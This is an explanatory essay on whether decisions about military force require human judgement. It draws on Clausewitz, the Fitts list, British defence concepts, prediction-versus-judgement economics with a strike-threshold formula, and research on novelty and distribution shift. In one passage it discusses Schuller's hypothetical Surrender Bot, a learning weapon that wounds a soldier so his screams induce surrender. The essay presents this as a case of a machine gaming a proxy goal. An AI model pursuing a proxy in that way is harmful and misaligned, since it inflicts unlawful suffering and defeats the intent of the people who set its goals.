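# What human cognition contributes to military judgement on the use of force

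## The claim that war needs human judgement, and where it comes from

The use of force is the application of military violence, from a state's choice to go to war down to a single strike. Many soldiers, scholars and officials hold that humans must make the critical decisions about it, meaning decisions on objectives or force where errors would be grave and hard to reverse. Some defend this view on legal or moral grounds, for instance that a person must answer for a killing. Others argue that such decisions require mental skills that people have and machines lack, or have only in part. This argument from ability is empirical, at least in its premises, and its sources are older than artificial intelligence (AI).

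A hypothetical case illustrates most of the issues. Soldiers hold a checkpoint on a road outside a town. A car approaches fast and passes the first warning sign without slowing, and the officer in charge has perhaps ten seconds to decide whether to order fire. The driver may be carrying a bomb, but he may also be rushing a sick child to hospital, his brakes may have failed, or the low sun may have hidden the sign. The officer tries to tell these apart from the available clues: the rear of the car rides low, the clinic lies on this road, and the cars behind have dropped back. The officer must also consider what firing would do. Shots at the engine might stop the car or kill a passenger, and killing a family might turn the town against the garrison for years, but a bomb that reaches the barrier will kill the soldiers there. Finally, the officer must guess whether a warning shot would make the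 driver brake or panic and accelerate, and whether anyone is watching to learn how the checkpoint reacts.

Even if the officer knew that the chance of a bomb was one in twenty, someone would still have to decide how much danger to the soldiers is worth accepting to spare a stranger who is probably innocent. A decision needs prediction, which fills in missing information, and separately needs judgement, which settles what matters and what to do.

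The claim is that people must make critical decisions about force because these decisions require three abilities that people have and machines do not have to the needed degree. The first is appreciating a novel situation, which means grasping what is going on, and what matters in it, when the circumstances do not closely match any earlier case. The second is inferring what a use of force would bring about beyond its immediate effect on the target. The third is anticipating how events will develop and what opponents will do, including opponents who adapt to what they see. This list has no single source and combines claims that appear separately, and with different emphasis, in military theory, engineering psychology and defence doctrine.

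Writers on the subject also use "judgement" in a wider sense, for the whole skill of deciding well, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive on autonomous weapons appears to have that sense. The claim that war needs human judgement also compares people with machines, though its defenders often state it as if it were only about people. Whether an officer is good or bad at all three things, an available machine may be better or worse at them.

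### The levels at which force is decided

The officer's order follows a long series of other decisions. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), a policy report for the international debate on lethal autonomous weapons, traces these decisions from the political leadership to the operator who carries out an attack. Political leaders choose whether to use armed force at all, a decision known as the resort to force. Strategic command turns their aim into military objectives. Operational command turns the objectives into concrete tasks, and tactical command directs the units, people and weapons that may meet the enemy. The vocabulary is Western, but most major militaries recognise the same levels of command.

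Decisions to use force at the political and strategic levels fall under the UN Charter, which prohibits force between states with narrow exceptions such as self-defence. Commanders from the strategic level down to the tactical must also observe international humanitarian law. Its main principles are military necessity, distinction between combatants and civilians, proportionality between expected civilian harm and military gain, and precautions in attack.

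By the time the car appears at the checkpoint, other people have already made many of the choices that will determine whether its driver lives. A cabinet has decided to intervene, a general staff has made the province an objective, a headquarters has told a battalion to hold the road, and someone has written the rules of engagement on when the officer may fire. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* compares these decisions to an iceberg, with the weapon's deployment as the visible part. A demand for "a human in the decision" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which decision. The human could be a president, a planner or a lieutenant, who need the three abilities in different proportions.

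The time available for these decisions also differs. Staffs who plan a strike through deliberate targeting can analyse the information rigorously. Dynamic targeting compresses largely the same steps for targets identified too late for the full process. The checkpoint decision is faster still, and it falls under direct contact and self-defence, a category the 2020 framework does not address.

These decisions are hard for four reasons. First, time is short. Second, information is missing. The officer does not know what is in the boot of the car, and a cabinet weighing war does not know what a rival government intends, which the rival may not have decided yet. Third, the opponent reacts, unlike a flood. If attackers learn that soldiers wave ambulances through, some will come in ambulances, and an ambulance will no longer be a reliable sign of safety. Fourth, errors are irreversible. Nobody can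 undo a death at a barrier, and a state that has started a war cannot restore the earlier position by stopping.

These features make the decision hard for any person or machine that takes it. People may well do a hard task badly, so none of these features is by itself a reason to prefer a human.

### Clausewitz on fog, friction and coup d'oeil

The best-known description of these difficulties comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, the year after his death. He wrote that three quarters of the factors on which action in war rests lie in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty. In his account, a commander receives plenty of reports, but they contradict one another, many are false, and fear leads people to believe and exaggerate bad news.

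Clausewitz used the term "friction" for what separates real war from war on paper. He held that everything in war is simple, but the simplest thing is difficult. An army consists of individuals, any one of whom can delay or spoil the whole. Chance also interferes, as when mist keeps a gun from firing at the right moment or a message from reaching the general, or rain makes a battalion late. Small failures that no planner could have listed in advance add up until the result falls far short of the intention. Clausewitz thought that officers could not learn from theory how much to allow for this, but could learn it from experience, which gives them a sense of what is possible on a given day.

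Clausewitz thought commanders needed coup d'oeil, French for "glance", to deal with the fog of war. Officers had long used the term for a quick eye for ground and distance. Clausewitz extended it to the mind's eye, to mean quickly recognising a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or would reach only after long study. He paired it with resolution, the courage to act on that truth even when it is only faintly seen, because a commander who sees correctly and then wavers gains nothing.

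Clausewitz's concepts of fog, friction and coup d'oeil give the military claim much of its vocabulary. Fog and friction explain why no plan or rulebook can settle matters beforehand, and coup d'oeil is a human ability that can. But the text supports less than the modern claim needs. Clausewitz's chapter on military genius compares gifted commanders with ordinary ones, and genius is rare. If critical decisions need coup d'oeil, most of the people who will make them lack it too. He also cited with approval Napoleon's remark that many of a commander's decisions resemble mathematical problems worthy of a Newton or an Euler. Clausewitz took this to show how much intellect the work demanded, but it hardly suggests that the work lies outside calculation.

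### The Fitts list

An explicit comparison of people with machines came later, from civil aviation. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered how to divide the work of a future air traffic control system between controllers and equipment. The ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, summed up their answer in two short lists, which engineers still call the Fitts list.

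| Humans surpassed the machines of 1951 in | The machines of 1951 surpassed humans in |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right time | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
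| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The entries that bear on war are improvisation, long-term memory, induction and judgement. The psychologists reasoned that a machine tries only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for, whereas a person with a complex problem may try many. They used "induction" to mean forming a new principle from many observations, and gave the original idea behind Einstein's theory as an example.

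Fitts and colleagues' account of judgement, in the wide sense of the word, comes close to what later writers mean by appreciating a novel situation. They describe a controller who meets an emergency that is not exactly like any he has seen. If he has been well selected and trained, he works out a response from similar cases that he has lived through or heard about. They attributed this ability largely to the way people store experience and retrieve the relevant part of it. The summary at the front of their report lists "memory" where the body lists judgement. They added that nobody had yet built this ability into a machine.

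They thought men were poor monitors, prone to boredom and inattention over long quiet periods. They therefore proposed that machines should monitor men, so that safety would not depend on the person, with equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The military counterpart would be a system that blocks the release of a weapon against a hospital, whatever the officer orders. Anyone who takes a list of human strengths from this source should also address that proposal.

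Such lists are often criticised for going out of date. Fitts and colleagues anticipated this, noting that they could not foresee what machines engineers might one day build. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) revisited the comparison and found that people now considered machines superior in detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which the 1951 list had given to humans. This is evidence of opinion rather than measured performance. People still did not consider machines superior in improvisation, induction or judgement, so a defender of the claim that war needs human judgement can say that humans have kept the abilities that matter for it. But Fitts and colleagues had based their account of judgement mainly on long-term memory, and now that people credit machines with the better memory, that account needs another basis.

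The human column of Fitts's list may only record functions that nobody has yet managed to specify. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines complement each other and that comparing them skill by skill is a mistake, because a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable. Fitts himself had conceded the year before that if psychologists understood how a person performs some function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably build a device to match. The lack of such a device, he wrote, only indicated ignorance of psychology. If so, the human column is a sensible guide to designing equipment now, but a weak basis for saying what humans must always do.

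### The division of labour in British defence thinking

British defence planners have applied the same kind of comparison to war. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note that looks ahead to 2035, suggests judging whether an activity suits automation, as a rule of thumb, by how readily people can codify it. Clear rules, clear measures of success and recognisable features make an activity easier to automate. The mental effort a task takes a human is a poor guide. According to the note, accounting and medical diagnostics were proving easier to automate than waiting on tables.

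The UK Ministry of Defence expected robotic and AI systems to dominate observation, because learning systems increasingly outperform people at recognising objects and detecting patterns, and because surveillance produces more data than a human staff can process in time. Machines do not tire or lose concentration, but they can be deceived. In one example from the ministry's note, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence, after the image was altered in ways too slight for the human eye to see.

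The planners assigned people the tasks that depend on context or involve novel situations. Algorithms tend to fail abruptly when a situation is far outside their training data. People can approximate a response using skills they already have, and the planners judged that even an imperfect response of this kind is likely to work better than a machine's. Their example is an infantry assault in a city, where a soldier has to tell whether someone holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. They expected work that demands constant reassessment in cluttered surroundings to be among the last to be automated. They expected machines to carry out most of the actions in simple parts of the battlespace that contain only combatants.

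This account of human strengths covers the three abilities unevenly. It is most detailed on appreciating novel situations. On anticipation, it lists predicting human behaviour among the things algorithms do less well, but does not show that people do it well. On consequences, it offers little beyond the statement that risk "will remain a human responsibility", which assigns the task to people but leaves open whether they or algorithms would do it better.

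The UK Ministry of Defence also attached conditions that weaken any general claim that war must involve human judgement. Its note covers only narrow AI, or systems built for specific tasks, and states that its assumptions and deductions will no longer be valid when, or if, general AI approaches. The note lists images among the kinds of data that algorithms handle less well, but a few lines later it lists image recognition among the tasks at which machines increasingly outperform humans. It also accepts that some highly automated weapons might comply better than people with the legal principles of distinction and proportionality, in which case a state could find it difficult to justify not using them. Since 2018, single AI models that read text, interpret images and draw up plans have made the line between narrow and general AI hard to draw, so a comparison of humans and machines that depends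 on that line needs checking item by item.

The planners recommended teams of people and machines. They warned against automating everything possible and leaving people the rest, which they thought produces cheap systems with little resilience. Their model was a 2005 chess tournament open to any combination of players and computers. Two amateurs with three computers won it by directing the machines skilfully. The result shows that a good process could at the time beat both a stronger player and a stronger computer, but it doesn't establish that the human partner keeps adding something as the programs improve.

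British defence thinking in 2024 kept the division in much the same form, with machines analysing data too large and fast-moving for people, and people dealing with uncertainty through creativity, intuition and experience. One argument for this division is that present AI systems acquire knowledge without understanding it. Some who hold this view tie understanding to consciousness, and no test of performance could settle that version of the argument. The appeal to intuition is easier to examine. Intuition is fast because the brain relies on mental shortcuts, which generally work well but can lead to errors in novel or ambiguous situations. This is a problem for the appeal to intuition, because people are given the decision in those same situations under this division of labour.

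## Choosing objectives: why a forecast does not settle a decision

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) bases its account of military AI on the gap between prediction and judgement that the checkpoint officer faces. It concludes that an army's people matter more as the army relies more on AI.

### The four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which they match to the "OODA loop" of military writing (observe, orient, decide, act). At the checkpoint, the low rear of the car is data and the chance of a bomb is a prediction. Weighing the soldiers' safety against the driver's life is judgement, and the order to fire is the action. Prediction here includes recognising a tank in a photograph or translating an intercepted message, and Goldfarb and Lindsay held that nearly every impressive AI achievement up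 to 2020 was prediction in this sense.

Goldfarb and Lindsay base their argument about people on the economics of complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so organisations will make more predictions, and each one needs good data and a decision about what to do with the result. A headquarters that used to receive ten reports of possible targets a day might receive a thousand, and someone has to decide which are worth the risk. In a longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they added that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war, so they expected armies that adopt AI to face more friction and controversy.

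*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) sets out this argument formally. In ordinary decision theory, a person chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ. Each combination of action and state has a payoff u(x, θ), and the best action has the highest average payoff, given what the forecast implies about θ. The theory takes u as known. Agrawal and colleagues instead treat working out u as a separate task that takes effort, which they call judgement. In their example, a bank has to approve or refuse a card payment that may be fraudulent. Unless the bank is certain whether the payment is fraudulent, it needs to know the cost of refusing an honest customer and of paying a thief.

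The economist Andrea Prat thought this a real departure from existing work. In his *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), he wrote that almost all economists make the highly unrealistic assumption that the decision-maker knows the payoffs. A university can train a program to predict which applicants will get high grades, but the university does not know how far admitting them serves its long-term goals.

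The model supports the economic argument only under certain conditions. Agrawal and colleagues found that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. When there are very many possible states, the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it lets the organisation automate the whole decision, which could leave people with less to do. They also assume that only humans can exercise judgement, so their model is not evidence for that claim.

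Machines may also take on some of the judgement that complements prediction. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) extends the economic analysis of machine prediction to machine evaluation. A program that can score a thousand plans against a commander's stated aims does some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected to fall to staff officers, although someone still has to state the aims.

### Where automation should work

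Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

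Logistics and administration already have clear goals and good records from peacetime bureaucracy. When the goal is clear but data is sparse, a machine will pursue the goal based on bad predictions, and an autonomous weapon may fire on civilians or friendly troops. Intelligence work, by contrast, has plenty of data, but its relevance changes with the mission, and people have to notice when it no longer applies.

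The grid shows what Goldfarb and Lindsay expect, and they did not measure how people and machines perform in each cell. They describe the advantages as comparative, which in economics means that a person can have an advantage in strategy while being bad at it, provided that machines are even worse at it relative to their other work. Whether a task has sparse data is also less fixed than it was in 2020, because general-purpose models apply knowledge from other fields to tasks with few records of their own.

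Militaries have adopted AI more quickly than this account might suggest. According to Lawfare, military adoption is not following private-sector patterns, and the US military reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in initiating its operations in Iran. This is evidence that armies will use such systems close to important decisions, but it doesn't show that the model made the judgements or improved them.

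### A threshold for striking

A simple calculation shows what judgement adds to a forecast. Suppose a commander must strike a vehicle or hold fire, and the vehicle is either hostile or harmless. Let p be the probability that it is hostile, L1 the loss from striking a harmless vehicle, and L2 the loss from holding fire on a hostile one. Correct decisions have zero loss.

A strike is a mistake only if the vehicle is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L1. Holding fire is a mistake only if the vehicle is hostile, so its expected loss is p × L2. A commander who wants the smaller expected loss should strike when (1 − p) × L1 is less than p × L2, which rearranges to:

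p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

Now suppose that the best available forecast puts p at 0.8.

| Losses | Threshold | Expected loss from striking | Expected loss from holding fire | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 = 9, L2 = 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | Hold fire |
| L1 = 1, L2 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Strike |

Two commanders can accept the same forecast and give opposite orders without either reasoning badly. Better sensors might raise or lower the 0.8 probability that the vehicle is hostile, but more data on that question will not establish whether a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed attacker. The formula can also be used to work out the value judgement implied by a decision. An officer who fires on a one-in-twenty chance of a bomb is acting as if letting a bomb through were more than nineteen times as bad as killing an innocent driver.

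The same arithmetic shows a weakness in Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that human judgement becomes more valuable as machines get better at prediction. When p reaches 0.99, a commander will hold fire only if they think a wrong strike is more than ninety-nine times as bad as a missed attacker, so most disagreements about the losses no longer change the decision. The claim therefore depends on war remaining uncertain even with better machines. Goldfarb and Lindsay have reasons to expect that it will, chiefly that opponents will hide, deceive and change their methods. Even with certainty, commanders would still need some judgement, since during a ceasefire they may not want to strike a vehicle that is plainly hostile.

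L1 and L2 also combine value with fact. How bad it is to kill a family at the checkpoint depends partly on whether the town will turn against the garrison, which is a question of fact that a machine might help to answer. Judgement in the narrow sense covers only how much that outcome matters. Judgement is also needed before the calculation starts, because someone has to decide what "hostile" means, including whether it covers a driver who delivers food to fighters.

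The formula also puts every loss on one scale, and many people would reject that for some acts. Someone who thinks deliberately attacking civilians is wrong, whatever the gain, will rule it out before comparing any losses.

### Why war aims resist numbers

This arithmetic suits a single strike because somebody has already decided what the fighting is for. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe defining the utility function (u in the formal model) as the "consummate act of judgment". For an army, this means setting its objectives and the limits it must respect, such as rules of engagement.

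The Korean War shows why it is hard to give objectives fixed weights. In June 1950 the UN Security Council recommended that member states help South Korea repel the North's invasion. After the successful landing at Inchon in September, the United States and its allies adopted a larger aim, a unified Korea. China then intervened, and by the following spring the US government was ready to settle for a ceasefire near the old border. Washington wanted to save South Korea, unify the peninsula and avoid a wider war with China, but trying to unify the peninsula made a wider war more likely. Any weights a planner had written down in September would have been out of date by December. The people in charge also disagreed. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, pressed publicly to widen the war against China, and President Truman dismissed him in April 1951.

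*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article on the institutions AI depends on, describes difficulty in setting objectives as normal. War colleges teach strategists to define clear goals and measures of success, but in practice the goals are ambiguous, contested and changing, and armies resort to measuring their own activity. Political factions disagree about war aims and negotiating terms, parts of the military about strategy, and interest groups about which targets are legitimate.

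The article tests war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning. War fits most of them poorly, including clear feedback on definable goals and a problem that does not change quickly. It fits tolerance for error better, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss. But they accept far less error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation, and deciding how much to accept also takes judgement.

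An older case in the same article is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan of the 1980s for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could build reliable software for it. He found it inconceivable that anyone could prove even a small part of the software correct. He did not know what such a proof would mean, since nobody could specify what the software had to do.

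The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short version of this argument for general readers, goes too far when it treats the aims, resolve and risk tolerance of the leaders involved in the war in Ukraine as questions of value that only humans can answer. That is right for each leader's own choices, but officials in Washington have to predict Vladimir Putin's tolerance for risk as they would any other fact.

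None of this shows that people are good at choosing war aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves write that judgement is hard, especially when lives are at stake. A cabinet that cannot agree on its aims cannot give them to either a machine or a general.

### Goals that a machine can count

In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019), Alan Schuller, a US Marine Corps lieutenant colonel at the Naval War College, argues that an AI weapon's ability to comply with international humanitarian law depends partly on whether people can express its goals as numbers. They can do this with "Do not kill more than five civilians", if the machine can recognise a civilian. For a goal like "Do the right thing", engineers can only substitute a proxy, a countable quantity that they hope will track it.

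Schuller's favourable example is an uncrewed submarine that hunts enemy submarines. It uses sound, radio signals and movement to calculate a percentage certainty that a contact is an enemy, and attacks if the percentage is above a cutoff that humans have set. The cutoff serves the same purpose as the threshold L1 / (L1 + L2). Separate rules can forbid an attack, for instance when the target is in a harbour. The law is easier to apply here because few civilians travel underwater.

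Schuller's unfavourable example is an imaginary robot called Surrender Bot, which enters buildings ahead of the infantry, armed with a powerful laser. Its makers want to win with as few deaths as possible, so the robot learns which uses of the laser make enemy soldiers surrender. It sometimes wounds a man so that his screams will make the others give up. This serves its makers' goal, but the law forbids using a weapon intending to cause unnecessary suffering, and there is no accepted measure of which suffering is unnecessary. The makers could restrict the robot to killing instantly or waiting. Schuller thought this would make it predictable, give up much of the advantage of a learning system, and probably lead it to kill more people than necessary.

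Proxies cause trouble in human organisations too. Prat describes a tension between giving managers a simple, measurable mission, which motivates them but may serve the real purpose poorly, and a vaguer mission that is closer to that purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a similar critique of automated targeting, which holds that a model of war "premised on being entirely calculable" can put efficiency ahead of whether the fighting achieves anything, and can serve as cover for institutional power.

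Part of Schuller's argument, the need for numerical goals, is out of date. He based it on a 2018 interview with machine-learning researchers at OpenAI and expected the need to last for at least the foreseeable future, but people now instruct language models in ordinary words. An officer could ask one to plan a raid that avoids unnecessary suffering, and its plan would take some account of that phrase. Developers still use numerical scores in training, but the person giving the order need not supply them. Testing is still difficult. Before such a system can be approved for use, someone has to decide which answers count as correct and how many errors are acceptable, and lawyers disagree about what "unnecessary" means, as they do about the rule against excessive civilian harm.

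### Stating values in advance

If objectives are the human part of the work, people could state them beforehand and leave the rest to machines. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one act of human judgement can cover many cases where someone can define precisely which conditions call for which action. They compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses have an obvious treatment, but the treatment of diabetes or depression depends on the patient. Armies already do something similar with rules of engagement.

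Stating values in advance has advantages. A government can take time for debate and legal advice before setting a threshold, while a frightened officer may have ten seconds to decide. Values can still be stated in advance when aims change, because people can update the settings. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that Kumashiro, a US officer, suggested an AI program could embody part of a commander's intent, with parameters that the commander could adjust for everyone's AI advisers at once.

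The method fails when nobody foresaw the choice. Surrender Bot's makers might never have thought to forbid wounding a man to make him scream, and a commander can adjust a setting only after noticing that it no longer fits. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such cases to be common in war, so junior soldiers will also have to exercise judgement. They cite US Marine general Charles Krulak's idea of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose small decisions have large political effects. It is an open question whether such cases are too varied to codify, and the answer may differ between a city and the deep sea. Where people can codify them, the argument from objectives requires a human to set the values but doesn't require a human at each strike.

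### Predicting what a commander would value

A more difficult objection is that a model could learn the values themselves. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb denied this in their book *Prediction Machines*, arguing that only humans provide judgement because only humans can express the relative rewards of different actions. In their formal paper, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that working out payoffs requires human understanding and "is not a prediction problem". But they also defined prediction as using known information to generate new information, and by that definition a machine might predict a particular commander's preferences from his past choices.

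An observer can use the threshold formula to infer from a commander's decisions how he weighs a wrong strike against a missed attacker. Suppose that, over many exercises, he always strikes when the estimated probability of hostility is 0.92 or more and always holds fire when it is 0.88 or less. If he accepts the estimates and follows the formula, he treats a wrong strike as between about seven and eleven and a half times as bad as a missed attacker. The observer could not have inferred this ratio from data on hostility.

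However, this inference is fragile because a commander's choices alone do not distinguish his values from his beliefs. If he strikes at an estimate of 0.8, he may care equally about both errors, or he may care far more about wrong strikes but privately believe that the true figure is 0.95. His choices may also reflect fatigue, fear or a mistake he would take back. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe a long tradition in behavioural science of using data on people to test theories of the mind. A program that only matches past behaviour can skip that step and learn the mistakes along with the values. Records are also scarcest for the decisions where they would matter most, since few leaders choose to go to war more than once or twice.

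Asking people directly helps with some of this. A language model can question a commander about hypothetical cases and draw on doctrine, law and history to fill the gaps. Researchers can measure how well such a model predicts a commander's considered preferences, and it would be unwise to assume that its predictions will always be poor. The claim that machines cannot represent human objectives is therefore a weak reason for keeping humans in the decision.

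### Who may set the ends

Being able to represent an objective is different from having the authority to set it. A polling company might predict exactly how a parliament will vote on going to war, but the vote, not the prediction, commits the country, because the constitution gives the decision to the members and their voters can remove them. Truman, not MacArthur, was entitled to set the aims of the Korean War, whichever of them understood it better.

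This gives a reason for human control over ends that does not depend on human skill, so better machines would not remove it. A state could pass a law giving a machine the power to choose war aims, but the objection to that law would concern legitimacy and accountability, not the machine's ability.

The argument from authority applies most clearly to the choice of war aims, limits and acceptable losses. It applies less clearly to judging whether a given car is dangerous, because the officer is then applying standards that others have set. The argument also rules out humans who lack the authority to make such choices. Schuller notes that an AI's goals may reflect its programmers' value judgements without those judgements becoming the machine's own. If a contractor sets a decision-support system to flag vehicles as targets at a probability of 0.8, and officers strike whatever it flags, the contractor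 has in effect decided that a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed attacker. Although an officer approves every strike, anyone with the authority to set that ratio may never have considered it.

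## Appreciating a novel situation

The case for preferring an officer to a machine when judging whether a speeding car is a threat depends on ability, first of all the ability to appreciate a novel situation. Authority can explain why a parliament, and not a polling company, takes a country to war, but it gives much less reason to prefer the officer here.

### Four kinds of novelty

Every situation differs from earlier ones in some detail, so the claim that people cope better with novelty depends on which differences count as novel. The checkpoint can illustrate four kinds of difference.

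The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance of a known type. The officer has never seen this car, but has seen many like it, driven by people who brake late. Another kind is a new combination of familiar elements, as when an ambulance arrives in the middle of a wedding convoy, sitting low at the rear as if heavily loaded. The officer knows ambulances, heavy loads and weddings, but not how to interpret them together.

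In a changed regime, things look the same as before but mean something different, for example because attackers have begun to use ambulances or a ceasefire took effect at noon. Finally, the case may not fit any existing category. Suppose the car has no driver, in a war where no one has yet encountered a remotely driven bomb. The officer's usual explanations (a bomber, a frightened parent, failed brakes) all assume a driver, and a warning shot works only if there is a driver to frighten.

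Novelty also depends on who or what is judging. A system trained on records from a thousand checkpoints may have many examples of a situation that a lieutenant in his first week has never seen. But the lieutenant may have heard on the radio about a ceasefire that is too recent to be in the system's records, which end last month.

### Distribution shift

A machine-learning system uses past examples to estimate what is probably true, given what its sensors record. Let x stand for the sensor record and y for the truth, such as "bomb" or "no bomb". The pattern in the examples has two parts:

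P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each kind of record appears, and P(y | x) is how likely each possible truth is, given the record. Good test results are a reason to trust the system on new cases that follow the same pattern. Distribution shift is a change that makes present cases differ systematically from the examples, and it affects the four kinds of novelty differently.

A new instance of a known type involves no shift, but a new combination changes P(x), the distribution of records, because records that were rare or absent in the examples now appear. The old relation between record and truth may still hold, but the system had little data on such records from which to learn it. Schieman (2024) writes in *LAWS and the Law*, an article on lethal autonomous weapon systems, that learned systems usually interpolate well between known cases but struggle to extrapolate beyond them.

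A changed regime alters P(y | x), which is harder to notice. Suppose one in 1,000 ambulances in the training records carried a bomb, but after a change of tactics one in 20 does. The system will still report a risk of 0.1 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent, and nothing in a photograph of an ambulance will reveal the error. When no category exists for a situation, the right answer is not among the system's options, so it can only divide its confidence among wrong answers and may place nearly all of it on one.

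People have the same problem, and an officer who has waved ambulances through for three months has also learned an outdated estimate of how often they are a threat. But the officer can also use reports, so news of an ambulance bombing in the next province can change the estimate before another ambulance arrives. A classifier that takes only photographs cannot use such a report, while a general-purpose language model can if someone gives it the text. How much a shift matters therefore depends partly on what information the system receives after training.

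### How people make sense of the unfamiliar

Clausewitz called this kind of quick insight coup d'oeil but did not explain how it worked. Later writers have proposed several mechanisms. The most widely used framework in engineering comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, who defined situation awareness in a 1995 paper in *Human Factors*. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* lists her three levels as perceiving the elements of the environment within a volume of time and space, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their likely future status.

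At the checkpoint, perception covers the car's speed, its low rear and the gap behind it. Comprehension means realising that the other drivers have dropped back because they are afraid of this car. Projection means predicting that the car will reach the barrier in ten seconds. Each level depends on the one before, so an officer who misses the gap cannot wonder what it means. Novelty mostly impairs comprehension, since the officer may see that the driver's seat is empty but not know what that means. The framework identifies what an operator needs to know, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes to understand an unfamiliar scene, and none of its levels is unique to people.

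John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, put comprehension at the centre of his observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. Popular versions show the four steps as a circle to be completed faster than the enemy. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) explains that Boyd's own fuller version gives the largest role to orientation, in which a person makes sense of a situation by taking apart and recombining cultural traditions, genetic heritage, earlier experience and new information. Orientation affects what people look for and which options occur to them, and the results of their actions then change their orientation. An officer who lost a friend to a car bomb last week will notice at once that a car is low at the rear, while one who grew up where families load their cars to the roof may barely register it.

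Critics have called Boyd's loop too simple, pseudoscientific and short of empirical support. Its defenders reply, according to Johnson, that Boyd meant it as an analogy, not as a tested model. That is a fair defence, but an analogy is not evidence that people orient themselves well. The same experience that helps an officer read a scene quickly can also lead the officer to mistake an overloaded car for a car bomb because there was one the week before.

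Neither Endsley's levels nor Boyd's loop specifies what kind of inference people use to work out what clues mean. The usual candidate is abduction, or inference to the explanation that best accounts for what someone observes. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction draws a general rule from many cases. Abduction starts from a surprising fact and looks for an explanation that would make it unsurprising. Suppose the driverless car holds a perfectly straight course, and a man on the hill is watching it with a device in his hands. Remote control would explain all of this, whereas failed brakes would leave the empty seat and the man unexplained.

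The officer has to think of remote control as an explanation and then prefer it to the alternatives. Probability theory helps with the second step, because it gives rules for shifting belief between explanations as evidence comes in, but it does not supply an explanation that nobody has listed. Abduction therefore matters most where no category exists. Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model suits those cases least, because it starts with recognising a type of situation. Abduction can also fail, because if nobody has thought of the true explanation, the best one available will be false.

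The last proposed mechanism, awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge, is a partial safeguard against that. It is part of metacognition, the wider ability to monitor one's own thinking. An officer who realises that none of the explanations fits can move people back from the barrier, ask for help or choose whatever action is easiest to reverse. Without this safeguard, a system can make mistakes with high confidence, as the classifier did when it labelled a panda as a gibbon.

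### Johnson's argument that machines lack these abilities

Johnson, of the University of Aberdeen, uses this material to argue that AI cannot effectively or reliably complement humans in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. He reasons that war is non-linear (effects are not proportional to causes) and the opponent reacts, so events do not repeat in the way statistical learning requires. Data is also sparse where the stakes are highest. Nobody has records of a nuclear war, so a system built to predict how a nuclear-armed rival would behave in a crisis would have to learn from simulations. If the strategic situation then changed, the system's goals might no longer match it.

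According to Johnson, people use abduction and introspection to think laterally and adapt, and rules of thumb to decide quickly under stress. He grants that rules of thumb produce biases and blind spots, and claims only that orientation, together with luck, gives humans "a sporting chance" of clear-eyed judgements in war. He considers the failings of machine learning in new situations structural, so a patch cannot fix them.

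Part of this argument applies to people as well as machines. If war is unpredictable because small differences have large effects, a general cannot predict it either. Data about nuclear war is scarce, but so is human experience of it, and Johnson says that human intuition depends on experience and memory. The rest of his argument is that people reason abductively and know their own limits, and that machines do neither. He cites other work to support this, but no test in which people and machines faced the same unfamiliar problem. He also wrote in July 2022, before general-purpose language models came into wide use, and his examples of machine success were systems built for narrow tasks, such as playing StarCraft II or flying simulated dogfights.

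### Which facts are relevant

A different argument is that any scene contains more facts than anyone can consider, so appreciating it means picking out the few that bear on the decision. Those facts are hard to state in advance. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, uses the example of a rule he gives his son, "Don't hit people". He means something closer to never hitting anyone who is not physically harming you, but that is also incomplete, and he cannot list the circumstances in which harming someone is justified. He could add "unless it is strictly necessary", but then his son would have to work out what is necessary.

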